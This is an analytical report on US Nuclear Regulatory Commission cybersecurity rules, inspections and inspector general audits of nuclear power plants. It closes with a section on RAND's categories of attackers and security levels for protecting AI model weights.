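| 3. Isolation | Install firewalls or one-way devices between lower and higher security levels |
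| 4. Portable media | Control memory sticks, laptops and the portable equipment used to maintain and test CDAs |
| 5. Tampering | Look for signs of interference, for example with tamper tape or checks during security rounds |
| 6. Most important assets | Apply security controls to a small set of CDAs that could affect critical safety equipment |
| 7. Monitoring | Check that the controls on that small set keep working |
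| 8. Full implementation | Carry out everything else in the cybersecurity plan |

Isolation was a sensible early step because one device at a network boundary protects every asset behind it, while most technical controls have to be applied to each asset separately. All licensees eventually chose a data diode for the boundary between their plant systems and the site's business network. Milestone 4 dealt with the main route of attack that isolation leaves open.

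Most of the work was in Milestone 8, for which licensees still had to work through the full list of controls for every asset outside the small set in Milestone 6. Inspectors also left several subjects for the full inspections, including supply chains, incident response and data integrity. Between 2013 and 2017, a typical CDA was therefore behind a firewall or data diode and subject to rules on memory sticks, but it might still have had unneeded programs on it.

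### The first inspections and the asset lists

The NRC began inspecting the first seven milestones in 2013 and had inspected every licensee by 2016. In a second phase, the NRC says, inspectors checked that licensees had corrected the deficiencies found in the first. Inspectors and licensees were both new to the work. E&E News quoted Amy Roma, a nuclear regulation lawyer, as saying that many early inspectors came from banking or other non-industrial backgrounds.

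By March 1, 2014, inspectors had found violations of Milestone 2 in which licensees had left out of their lists assets that the NRC thought needed protection. The violations were of low safety significance. A citation would have made a violation a formal enforcement matter, but the NRC did not issue one if the licensee had made a "good faith" effort to comply with any of the first seven milestones. Licensees corrected their programmes before the full-implementation deadline.

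In its 2014 petition, NEI cited these violations as evidence that the rule's wording was unclear. It also complained that they had cost licensees money and given the public an "incorrect impression" of poor preparedness. The NRC denied the petition in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021), where it treated the violations as part of learning to apply the rule. The agency had introduced the programme in phases partly to find such mistakes early, and it saw no evidence that the public had formed a bad impression.

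Later statements by NRC staff give NEI's reading some support. In July 2021 staff briefed the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In the transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NRC, 2021), agency cybersecurity specialist Eric Lee says that NRC regulations use the term "important to safety" without defining it, so people might picture different equipment. A licensee may therefore have left out a device because the term was unclear, not simply because it had failed to learn the rule.

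But a narrower rule would not have solved all the problems that inspectors found. Four lessons from the first inspections appear in a December 2016 presentation by Lawson-Jenkins, in *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*. Each concerns a need for better guidance:

- **Identifying assets:** licensees needed to know what hardware and software each device contained, and which test tools or vendor websites could offer a way into it.
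- **Choosing controls:** with thousands of assets at some plants, licensees needed to consider what an attack on each one could do.
- **Portable media:** licensees needed a clearer definition of these devices and a safe procedure for moving files from a vendor to a CDA.
- **Measuring effectiveness:** licensees needed a way to show that their controls achieved the intended result.

A plant with only fifty CDAs would still need to know what software they ran and how to update them safely. To illustrate the last lesson, Lawson-Jenkins described a licensee that claims a device is protected from malware. The licensee could support the claim with combined evidence from six controls, including intrusion detection, software updates and checks for unauthorised changes.

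The NRC's decision not to cite good-faith violations was reasonable while the guidance was still changing. Licensees had less reason to argue over every omission and more time to fix their lists. The decision also makes the early record harder to interpret, because the NRC's account doesn't include totals for the violations it found or those it chose not to cite.

Some licensees thought individual inspectors had been too strict. At a public meeting on December 6, 2016, someone asked how the NRC would deal with the "zero-risk approach" that inspectors had sometimes taken. The NRC's *Public Meeting Summary Regarding Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cyber Security Inspections* (2016) records the answer that all cybersecurity inspectors would receive further training and that headquarters staff would join inspections to make them more consistent.

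### The full inspections, 2017 to 2021

The NRC planned two full inspections in 2017, 18 in 2018, 24 in 2019 and 13 in 2020, according to James Beardsley, who headed the agency's cybersecurity branch (*Full Implementation Cyber Security Inspections*, 2018). Inspectors had completed 24 inspections by the end of March 2019 and all of them by June 2021, about six months later than planned. They carried out 58 in total, one more than scheduled.

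Each inspection took two separate weeks at the site, plus preparation and document review elsewhere. The team had two NRC inspectors and two contractors who supplied the technical expertise. Inspectors chose a sample of systems and assets, based mainly on their importance to plant safety. They examined the equipment, interviewed staff and compared the controls with the licensee's documents. They also checked the devices at network boundaries, but did not routinely review the logs from every device. The inspections also covered training, purchasing and drills for responding to an attack.

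The inspections were hard to schedule. The inspection procedure gave an estimated range of hours, and none of the 18 inspections completed in 2018 fell within it. Twelve took longer, four of them by more than 30 percent, and the other six took less time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General attributed the variation to differences in the sites, their documents and how well licensees had prepared.

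#### What the public figures include

The NRC told the advisory committee that the full inspections had produced "a number of very low safety significance findings" but did not say how many. Its annual security reports to Congress do not give the number either, because they combine cybersecurity with ten other subjects, such as guard training, access control and fitness for duty.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2018 lists 164 security inspections at power plants, not counting mock armed attacks. Those inspections produced 101 findings, all of very low significance. The report for 2019 lists 170 inspections and 97 findings, of which 96 were of very low significance.

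The NRC withholds the subject of the remaining finding. Its website also hides the exact severity of security findings above the lowest level by showing them all in blue, whether they are rated white (low to moderate), yellow (substantial) or red (high). The staff's description of the cybersecurity findings suggests that the more serious finding in 2019 concerned something other than cybersecurity, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

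A finding at the lowest level, green, does not lead to extra inspections. The licensee normally enters the problem in its corrective action programme and fixes it. A green rating and a fix are reassuring about the individual fault, but they do not measure whether a skilled attacker could have got in.

#### Recurring faults

NRC staff described several faults that they had seen at more than one plant:

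- **Asset assessments:** some licensees had documented their CDAs poorly. Staff did not think this had left the assets unprotected, but it could make later changes harder to analyse.
- **Known vulnerabilities:** licensees struggled to collect reports of newly discovered flaws and work out which of their assets had them. Inspectors cited some violations.
- **Layered defence:** some licensees had not fully put in place the overlapping protections they had promised. Inspectors cited violations here too.
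- **Safety equipment:** some licensees had put systems in a class with lighter protection when the NRC thought they needed the full set of controls. The lighter class had only about 12 to 15 controls.

Beardsley had also listed portable media in August 2018 as an area that needed more guidance, almost two years after Lawson-Jenkins did.

The difficulty with known vulnerabilities is the most worrying of these faults, as the Slammer incident showed, and may be partly a result of long asset lists. Greg Halnon, a member of the advisory committee, asked whether listing too many CDAs had used up the resources licensees needed for later tasks, or whether the problems were specific to particular licensees. Beardsley answered that both were true.

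Some licensees had given safety equipment too little protection while spending effort on devices that did not matter. This complicates NEI's argument that licensees were protecting too much, because shortening the list would fix only the wasted effort.

#### No simulated attacks

In 2018, the NRC tested plants' physical defences directly in 21 force-on-force inspections, each with two planned exercises. The defence was effective in 39 exercises and ineffective in one. Another had an unclear result, and the NRC cancelled one because of bad weather. The cybersecurity inspections had no equivalent test. At the 2016 meeting, the NRC said it had never simulated a cyber attack on a plant but might do so in the future. Industry representatives said licensees had not hired outside hackers either, though their corporate computer departments ran penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

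When an advisory committee member raised the subject in 2021, Beardsley gave two reasons for not trying to break into plant networks. Interfering with an operating reactor would be too risky, and data diodes made a test unlikely to add anything. An attacker would have to get around the diode, for example with portable media or through a supplier, and inspectors were already examining those routes.

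The first reason is strong for a running plant but does not rule out tests on a copy of its equipment. The second is weaker. Another committee member, Jose March-Leuba, warned against overestimating the diode's protection, since an insider could add a small wireless chip and use the mobile phone network. Beardsley replied that licensees do not allow wireless connections to CDAs and scan for unexpected networks. A simulated attack could test whether the scans would find such a chip in time, which inspectors could not learn just by confirming that scans take place.

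### The inspector general's 2019 audit

The NRC's independent inspector general examined the interim inspections in 2014 and made no recommendations. The second audit, OIG-19-A-13, came out on June 4, 2019, when fewer than half the full inspections were complete. From August 2018 to March 2019, auditors read the rules and guidance, analysed inspection and staffing data, and interviewed people at the NRC, licensees and NEI. In October and November 2018, they also accompanied inspection teams to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and Waterford 3 in Louisiana.

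The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the inspections "generally provide reasonable assurance" that licensees adequately protect their systems. This is useful evidence that inspectors were thorough, but weaker evidence about the plants' defences, because the auditors assessed the inspection programme and did not test any plant against an attacker.

The auditors found two problems, the first of which was staffing. Of the 224 people in the regional divisions that carried out the inspections, 59 (26 percent) could already retire, and that share was due to reach 32 percent by the end of fiscal year 2020. People were leaving the NRC faster than it hired replacements. Its inspectors also had other duties, such as fire protection inspections, which left them less time to build cybersecurity experience. They depended on contractors for expertise that no full-time NRC employee could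 match, but staff did not know whether the agency would keep paying for contractors.

The second problem was that the NRC had no measures of how well a licensee's programme performed. Inspectors mainly checked whether the required parts were in place. The auditors noted that licensees already had information that could show more about performance, including results of laboratory tests on software updates and alerts from network monitoring systems. They also cited federal guidance that recommends testing industrial controls in a laboratory or on a replica, because ordinary security tools can disrupt working equipment.

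They therefore recommended that the NRC identify gaps in its inspectors' skills and plan how to fill them, for instance by hiring, training or moving staff between jobs. They also recommended that it work with industry on performance measures that licensees could use to show that their programmes remained effective.

### The NRC's own assessment and what followed

While the auditors were finishing their work, NRC staff carried out a wider review of the rule, the guidance, licensees' programmes and the inspections. They gathered evidence from January to May 2019 and completed the assessment in July. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) reported that the main area for improvement was deciding which assets are critical. The NRC released a summary but withheld an enclosure containing feedback on specific licensees.

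In *Nuclear Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment Next Steps and Action Plan* (2019), Shana Helton, the director responsible, told staff to draw up priorities by September 20 and to start on emergency preparedness assets without waiting for approval. Helton also warned that changes to one part of the programme must not harm another or create an unreasonable risk to the public.

Staff finished the action plan in October. Over the next two years, NEI wrote four papers, each on a different group of assets, and the NRC reviewed the papers. The target dates come from *2019 Cyber Security Assessment Action Plan* (Beardsley, 2019).

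| Assets | Target | Outcome | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | February 2020 | Workshop on using the new guidance, August 2020 | Licensees can take credit for other ways of performing the same function |
| Balance of plant | May 2020 | Accepted August 2020 | Most of these assets need fewer controls |
| Safety and important to safety | May 2020 | Accepted August 2020 | Ten steps for identifying the equipment; staff expected more systems to be protected |
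| Physical security | June 2020 | Accepted June 2021 | Tools such as digital rifle scopes need not be CDAs if they perform no security function and cannot harm an SSEP function |

Not all the changes reduced protection, which is consistent with inspectors having found mistakes in both directions. Licensees could use the papers without waiting for NEI to revise its main guides. This was faster than changing the rule, but the papers added to an already confusing set of documents. In June 2019 staff had planned to combine all the guidance in one document, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Completes Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment* (2019). Two years later, Halnon was still complaining to staff about "a lot of parallel documents".

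The action plan also led to a new inspection procedure, which the NRC issued on September 3, 2021, for routine inspections starting in 2022. The procedure shortened the time at each site from two weeks to one and emphasized performance more. Licensees could now submit their own measurements or the results of tests on replicas of their systems, and the NRC might then assign fewer resources to the inspection.

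The inspector general closed the recommendation on performance measures on September 15, 2021 (Rivera, 2021, *Status of Recommendations*). The staffing recommendation was already closed. Gavrilas (2021), in *Staff Response Update to the Office of the Inspector General’s Audit*, traced that closure to the agency's reply of July 3, 2019, but neither memo gives the date the inspector general agreed.

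The inspector general closed the recommendation on performance measures after reviewing the text of the new procedure and finding that it met the recommendation's intent. This was twelve days after the procedure was issued and more than three months before anyone used it. Licensees did not have to submit measurements or test results, so the procedure's effect would depend on whether they did.

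## Routine inspections since 2022 and the June 2026 audit

In 2022 the NRC added cybersecurity to its baseline inspections, the routine inspections that every operating plant receives. Inspectors visited each plant every two years until the end of 2025 and now visit every three years. On June 4, 2026, the agency's inspector general published an audit of the programme, OIG-NRC-26-A-03. The audit assessed the inspections favourably and counted 339 performance deficiencies at the plants.

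### One inspection from start to finish

An inspection begins about four months before the team arrives. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes this standard timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 120 days before the visit | Inspectors send a first request, for general information about the cybersecurity programme |
| 12 weeks before | The licensee's answer is due, 36 days after the request |
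| 8 weeks before | Inspectors send a second request, about the critical digital assets (CDAs) they have chosen |
| 4 weeks before | The second answer is due |
| The Friday before | Inspectors send their remaining questions, which the licensee must answer by the first day of the visit |
| Days 1 to 4 | The team walks through the plant, interviews staff and discusses possible problems |
| Days 4 and 5 | The team settles its findings and presents them to the licensee at an exit meeting |
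| Soon after the visit | NRC staff discuss the findings at an internal forum |
| Within 45 days | The NRC issues its report |

The team now has two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors and one contractor with technical expertise. The inspector general reports that teams had two contractors before 2026, and the December 2021 version of the NRC's inspection procedure described a team of one inspector and two contractors. The two inspectors each spend about 35 hours at the site. The current version, *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10, Cybersecurity* (2026), allows 63 to 77 hours for the pair.

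In that time, inspectors examine three critical systems: one safety system, one that is important to safety and one security system. They focus on changes since the last inspection. If the licensee has replaced a pump controller, for example, inspectors check that it analysed the security effects beforehand, put security requirements in the purchase contract and confirmed that the device was free of known flaws before using it. If nothing has changed, they can search a public database of software flaws for equipment worth examining.

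For safety equipment, the NRC suggests that inspectors choose systems by their Birnbaum value, a rough estimate of how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if one piece of equipment failed. A value above one in a million is significant. Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 10 in a million per year, and 13 in a million with one pump out of service. The pump's value is 3 in a million, so the system that controls it is a good candidate for inspection. This method helps inspectors spend a short visit on important equipment, but it measures the effect of only one failure at a time. A device might have a low value because the plant has a backup, even though an attacker could disable both.

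Security equipment has no such number, so inspectors consider what the licensee would have to do if it lost the function, such as posting extra guards. Inspectors may leave out low-consequence devices and limit emergency preparedness and important-to-safety devices to a tenth of the sample.

Inspectors must check how the licensee monitors its controls, maintains its layered defences and manages changes. A closer review of incident response plans, drills, staff training and changes to the cybersecurity plan is optional. Since July 2025 the NRC has told inspectors to do the minimum that each procedure requires, so many plants may not get the optional review.

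After the visit, the Cyber Security Issues Forum discusses every proposed finding. The inspection team, its branch chief, headquarters cybersecurity staff and a representative of each of the other three NRC regions attend. They compare the findings with decisions at other plants, and the inspecting region may then change a finding's severity or drop it. The forum is a sensible check on individual inspectors, but the licensee hears the findings at the exit meeting, before the forum meets, and may never learn why one changed.

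### The inspector general's method and verdict

The auditors worked from May 2025 to February 2026. They interviewed NRC staff, inspectors and contractors, sent licensees a voluntary survey, and analysed findings, schedules and time records. In August 2025 they visited the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania to observe an inspection, which they followed from planning to final report.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the programme was "fundamentally robust and adaptive to emerging cyber threats". The auditors used "robust" to mean that the programme had qualified inspectors, effective processes and enough resources. They used "adaptive" to mean that the NRC learned from earlier inspections, used experts who followed current threats, talked to the industry and updated its advanced training. Neither definition covers how well a plant would withstand an attack, so the conclusion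 has the same limit as the 2019 audit's.

#### Disagreement over controls

Inspectors and licensees often disagreed about what counted as applying a control properly. At Beaver Valley, the auditors heard several such discussions, and inspectors judged some controls differently than the licensee had expected. If a plan requires a licensee to remove unnecessary programs from a device, for example, the licensee might think the vendor's list of installed programs is enough evidence, while an inspector might expect a scan of the device.

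NEI 08-09 and RG 5.71, the guides behind the plants' 147 controls, do not settle such questions. Licensees therefore learned what the NRC expected through unrecorded conversations at inspections and conferences. Inspectors told the auditors that they too wanted more examples of past decisions. The NRC had last updated its examples of minor issues in November 2023, before the first round of inspections was complete.

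The inspector general recommended more guidance on applying and judging controls. NRC staff replied that they had deliberately set no specific criteria, to give licensees flexibility. That is a fair reason under a performance-based rule, but without specific criteria, consistent results depend heavily on the inspectors' judgement.

#### Inexperienced inspectors

The NRC had 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, with about three years' experience on average. Some had more than six years, but eight had less than one. To stay qualified, an inspector needs to take part in only one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting.

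The auditors thought the NRC was missing opportunities to train inspectors. Its contract with the outside experts included quarterly training sessions, but the agency had not asked for them because of the contractor's scheduling problems. New inspectors could also learn how colleagues judge findings by attending the forums. About 80 people are invited to each forum, but only four inspectors who were not required to attend came to the one on Beaver Valley.

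#### Late requests for information

The auditors analysed 109 first requests for information. Inspectors sent 64 percent of them less than 120 days before the visit, and 46 percent of the requests gave the licensee less than the standard 36 days to answer. Thirteen had deadlines of 20 days or less, some as short as eight. Nine of the 11 licensees that answered the survey said the first request included unnecessary or redundant information.

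Licensees consistently met the deadlines anyway, so the late requests mostly meant extra work for their staff. Late requests can also make an inspection worse, because the team has less time to read the answers and choose which systems to examine. At Beaver Valley, inspectors sent the third request on a Wednesday instead of a Friday. Plant staff felt better prepared, and the inspectors identified possible problems early. This is only one case, but sending a request two days earlier takes almost no extra effort.

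#### The nine recommendations

NRC staff replied to the recommendations on July 10, 2026. The table shows five of the nine recommendations and the staff's replies, as recorded on the NRC Office of the Inspector General's web page tracking the audit, *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*.

| Recommendation | Staff's reply |
|---|---|
| Issue guidance on applying and judging controls | Partly agreed. They would not revise the guides again, but would review the consistency of inspections by September 30, 2027 |
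| Explain the forum in the inspection procedure | Partly agreed. They would clarify the forum's own charter instead |
| Require periodic refresher training | Agreed. Inspectors would have to attend the annual meeting or watch a recording |
| Schedule and record training by contractors | Partly agreed. They would share recordings, but budget cuts in 2027 and 2028 would limit new training |
| Avoid requesting documents the NRC already has, and set clear dates | Partly agreed. They had already shortened the first request and set dates in February 2026 |

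The inspector general accepted these replies but closed only the last recommendation at that point. For that recommendation, staff explained that inspectors normally delete a licensee's documents after issuing their report, so they have little to reuse at the next inspection except the cybersecurity plan.

The other four recommendations concern how staff record their hours. The inspector general wanted the NRC to train staff on the right billing codes, add those codes to the forum's charter, write clearer guidance on codes for security oversight, and create project codes for oversight work. Eight inspectors had charged cybersecurity work to a safety code, and one inspection appeared to have taken 14 hours because an inspector had recorded another 29 hours under the wrong code. The auditors found no incorrect bills, but the NRC uses these records to estimate how long inspections take.

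### Findings per inspection

Inspectors identified the 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025. The deficiencies involved 73 controls in NEI 08-09, so about half of the controls had at least one deficiency somewhere. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* gives separate figures for 2024, and the next annual report gives them for 2025.

| Period | Inspections | Findings or deficiencies | Average per inspection |
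|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to September 2025 | About 101, at 27 a year | 339 deficiencies | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 27 | 56 findings | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 26 | 41 findings | 1.6 |

Dividing the 339 deficiencies by the 109 information requests that the auditors analysed gives a slightly lower average, 3.1. Either way, the average for the whole period is higher than the average for 2024 or 2025, so the early inspections must have averaged more. If the two kinds of count are comparable, at least 242 of the 339 deficiencies date from 2022 and 2023, or about 4.5 per inspection.

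The auditors' count of deficiencies and the NRC's count of findings may not be fully comparable. The NRC does not have to treat a minor deficiency as a finding, and the auditors may have counted a problem more than once if it involved several controls. The NRC reported that security findings of all kinds fell by 28 percent in 2024, to 123, which implies about 171 in 2023, the peak year. If all 242 deficiencies were findings, they would make up at least 70 percent of security findings in 2022 and 2023, whereas cybersecurity accounted for 46 percent of those at power plants in 2024. So high a share is possible, but the auditors probably used a broader count.

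The fall from 56 findings to 41 is easier to interpret, because both figures come from the same series. A government shutdown paused routine inspections for six weeks in late 2025, but inspectors completed 26 cybersecurity inspections, one fewer than the year before. Licensees may have improved, especially as most plants were on their second visit, but inspectors also did less. The NRC attributes the fall in security findings partly to its move towards "more risk-informed, performance-based inspection activities", and inspectors had been completing only the minimum number of samples since the middle of the year. The counts alone don't show how much of the fall was due to improvements at plants rather than lighter inspections.

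Even after the decline, 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025 concerned cybersecurity. Physical security subjects are older, so licensees have had longer to learn what inspectors expect. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to keep falling as licensees' programmes mature.

### How serious the findings were

Nearly all the recent findings had the lowest rating, which is green for most findings. The NRC rates some violations, such as those that were deliberate or interfered with its oversight, on a separate scale from IV, the least serious, to I.

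In 2024, 119 of the 121 security findings at power plants had the lowest ratings, green or level IV. Of the other two, one was above green and one was above level IV. In 2025, 59 of 61 findings had the lowest ratings and two were above level IV. The NRC does not publish the subjects of the four more serious findings. Even if all four concerned cybersecurity, 93 of the 97 cybersecurity findings in those two years had the lowest ratings.

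A plant can receive a green finding even when its defence fails. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC judged the defence ineffective in eight of its mock armed attacks, and according to the agency all eight resulted in green findings. A green cybersecurity finding is therefore also weak evidence that an attacker would have failed.

### What a deficiency count measures

A count of deficiencies is good evidence of lapses from the plan. It can show which controls licensees most often neglect, or whether the same mistake recurs at different plants. The 339 cases give the NRC much more to learn from than the known attacks on nuclear sites do.

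The count is much weaker evidence about whether the attacker in the design basis threat (DBT) would succeed. One plant might have five deficiencies, all for late reviews of user accounts on computers that nobody can reach from outside, while another has none but uses a virus scanner that would miss malware written for its pump controllers. The second plant would have the better record but might be easier to damage. Inspectors might not discover the gap in the scanner's coverage, because the plan may require only that the scanner is up to date and in use.

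The count also depends on which systems inspectors examine. They examine three per visit and found at least one or two problems at the average plant. The systems they did not examine probably have problems too, though not necessarily at the same rate, because inspectors choose the most important systems and licensees may look after those best.

#### Whether anyone attacks the plant

Like the full inspections before it, the standard inspection includes no live attack test. Under the NRC's procedure, however, a licensee can volunteer to build a virtual copy of its network and have testers attack the copy while NRC staff watch, at least 120 days before the site visit. The inspectors then decide whether the copy matched the real network and whether the attack was realistic enough to challenge it. If so, the test can replace several parts of the inspection, and the hours budgeted for direct inspection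 fall from about 70 to about 45. Several plants may share a test facility if the licensee shows that the facility accurately represents each plant.

This design is good because it avoids interfering with a running reactor, which was the NRC's main objection to attack tests, and rewards licensees for producing better evidence. However, the licensee runs the test, and the reward is only 25 hours of inspection time, which is unlikely to pay for an accurate copy of a plant's network. The option has existed in some form since the first round of inspections, but the auditors do not mention any plant that used it.

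Under the procedure, inspection reports also omit problems that a licensee finds in its own tests and handles properly. This encourages honest testing, because the licensee has less reason to make the tests easy. It would also make public finding counts even less useful for comparing plants, because a plant that tested itself rigorously and fixed ten weaknesses could have fewer findings than one that never looked for any.

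Licensees can also volunteer measurements, such as counts of unauthorised memory sticks connected to CDAs, known flaws not yet dealt with, or former employees' accounts left open too long. These measurements reveal more about daily performance than a document review does, but supplying them does not reduce inspection hours, so licensees have little incentive to do it.

For physical security, by contrast, the NRC ran 33 mock attack exercises in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. After 2028 the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts, which would bring the programme closer to the cybersecurity model.

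### The 2026 reductions

The NRC began cutting back its cybersecurity inspections in 2025, in response to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and the May 2025 executive order directing it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports the main changes, and the last two rows of the table reflect them.

| | 2022 to 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between inspections | 2 years | 3 years |
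| Inspections per year | 27 | 19 |
| NRC inspectors per team | 2 | 2 |
| Contractors per team | 2 | 1 |
| Inspectors' direct hours per year, at 70 per inspection | 1,890 | 1,330 |
| Contractor visits per year | 54 | 19 |

Inspectors' time at plants falls by about 30 percent and the number of contractor visits by about 65 percent. The cut in contractor visits is more worrying because the NRC relies on contractors for technical expertise. With 19 inspections a year and two inspectors on each, the 24 inspectors will also share only 38 places a year, down from 54, so new inspectors will gain experience more slowly.

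A longer interval also lets mistakes last longer. If a lapse is equally likely to begin at any time and only an inspection would reveal it, it lasts 18 months on average under the new schedule, up from 12, and at most three years, up from two. Licensees must check their own controls between inspections, which should catch many lapses sooner, but part of the purpose of inspections is to verify that licensees do so.

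There is a reasonable case for the cuts, because inspectors told the auditors that most plants' cybersecurity programmes had changed little since 2021, and findings were falling. Sending a full team every two years to read mostly the same documents is a poor use of experts. But attackers' methods can change even when a plant does not. In November 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had taken less than three months. A plant inspected just before that rise might not get another inspection team until 2029.

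Inspections have become less frequent, and attack testing remains voluntary. The cuts would be easier to defend if the NRC had moved some of the saved effort into attack tests, because one realistic test every three years might reveal more than two document reviews in the same period.

### No notifications under the 2015 rule

In addition to inspecting plants, the NRC requires licensees to notify it of cyber attacks under a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77. The NRC (2015) intended these reports to help it judge how reliable and effective licensees' cybersecurity programmes were. Existing plants had to comply by May 2, 2016. By June 2026, no licensee had filed a notification under the rule.

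The rule, set out in eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, has several deadlines:

- **One hour:** after discovering a cyber attack that harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness (SSEP) function.
- **Four hours:** after discovering an attack that could have harmed one, or a suspected attack by someone with access to the protected systems. The same deadline applies after telling another agency, such as the FBI, about certain events.
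- **Eight hours:** after learning of behaviour that may indicate someone is gathering intelligence or planning an attack on the protected systems.

Licensees must also record weaknesses in their cybersecurity programmes within 24 hours, but those records stay at the site. Most of the 339 deficiencies would belong in those records, so the absence of notifications is consistent with that total.

The simplest explanation is that few reportable attacks happened. Plants isolate their important systems, and an intruder who reaches only the business network has usually not harmed an SSEP function. The Wolf Creek intrusion, a year after plants had to comply, fits this explanation.

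The NRC also explains that licensees have reported cyber events under the general rules for safety and security events "in lieu of" the cybersecurity rule. The cybersecurity rule partly allows this, because an event that a licensee must report under the main safety rules needs no separate notification, though the licensee should still mark the report with the cybersecurity criteria that apply. The exemption does not mention the general security reporting rule, 10 CFR 73.1200, which the NRC says licensees also used. The agency does not say how many cyber events were reported this way.

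High thresholds are a less convincing explanation. The NRC did rewrite the one-hour reporting requirement after public comments. The draft covered "uncompensated" cybersecurity events, while the final version requires harm to an SSEP function, as the NRC's *Supporting Statement* explains. But the other thresholds are lower. A suspected attack by an employee must be reported within four hours, and suspicious behaviour within eight. In slides published by the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute had warned that the rule could produce a "substantial number of nuisance reports", so the industry, at least, did not expect the thresholds to exclude nearly everything.

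Wolf Creek is a useful test of the eight-hour reporting threshold. The intruders allegedly aimed to make later damage possible, which resembles planning for an attack. But the rule covers only planning against the protected systems, and the licensee may have had no evidence of that in 2017. Under a narrow reading of the rule, a licensee would not have to report an intruder one network away from its protected systems.

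The remaining possibility is that plants missed some attacks. There is no public evidence of this, but the absence of reports doesn't rule it out, because plants can't report attacks they don't notice.

Any rough estimate of the attack rate depends heavily on how many attacks plants detect and report. Ten years at about 55 plants is 550 plant-years. If reportable attacks happened independently at a steady rate, and plants detected and reported every one, ten years without a report would make a rate above about 3 in 550 plant-years unlikely at the 95 percent level. That rate is roughly one attack every three years across the country. If plants detected and reported only a tenth of attacks, the absence of reports would be consistent with about three attacks a year. Including attacks that licensees reported under other rules would raise both figures.

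Most likely, serious attacks were rare and licensees reported the events they noticed through familiar channels. The evidence that licensees are good at detecting attacks is much weaker. A test on a copy of a plant's network could provide better evidence by measuring how often staff notice an intruder who is definitely there.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing the separate notifications and having licensees report all cyber events under the general rules, depending on whether the events affect safety or security. This would remove a form that nobody uses. The NRC should still require licensees to label cyber events, because otherwise it will have no easy way to count them. It also needs to specify where to report suspected attack planning, because a planned attack has not yet affected any function.

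## Describing a cyber attacker for an AI lab

An AI lab, meaning a company that develops advanced AI models, can start from a more detailed description than the NRC's three words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, sorts cyber attackers into five categories by their people, skill, time, budget and prior access, and matches a security level to each. It covers only theft of the weights, including attempts to copy or mimic them. Later work has reused its 2024 numbers unchanged, although AI tools have since changed what a small group of attackers can do.

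### RAND's five categories

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It calls its categories "operational capacity" (OC).

| Category | People and skill | Time | Budget | Prior access and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
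| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. An insider has fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
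| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND uses team size as a measure of capability, defining each category as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of that size. This avoids the problem in the nuclear incidents, where defenders learned little from the number of attackers. Three people whose AI agents did the work of 100 specialists would have the labour of an OC4 operation, though not a state's legal cover or its access to communications networks.

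The categories also describe the operation rather than who the attacker works for. RAND puts capable hacker groups in OC2 when they carry out untargeted or low-priority attacks. The Wolf Creek campaign might have been no more than an OC2 or OC3 attack for most recipients of its fake emails. Stuxnet would be at least OC4.

### How the security levels follow

RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing weights and scored how likely one operation in each category would be to succeed with each technique. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores assume an average technology company with only basic security, unless the technique is a way around a particular defence, in which case the company has that defence. Here are six of the 38, from RAND:

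| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking through services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

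The last row is relevant to nuclear plants, which rely heavily on isolation. RAND's experts thought isolation would probably stop an OC4 operation but gave an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting past it.

Each score is for a single attempt. If a technique works 30 percent of the time (a score of 2) and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent. A lab that many people want to steal from should therefore take low scores seriously.

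RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. RAND initially assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the technique the measure counters. For example, OC4 is the lowest category that scores above 1 for getting a spy hired, so measures aimed at spies among job applicants would start at SL4. RAND adjusted these assignments after further discussion with experts.

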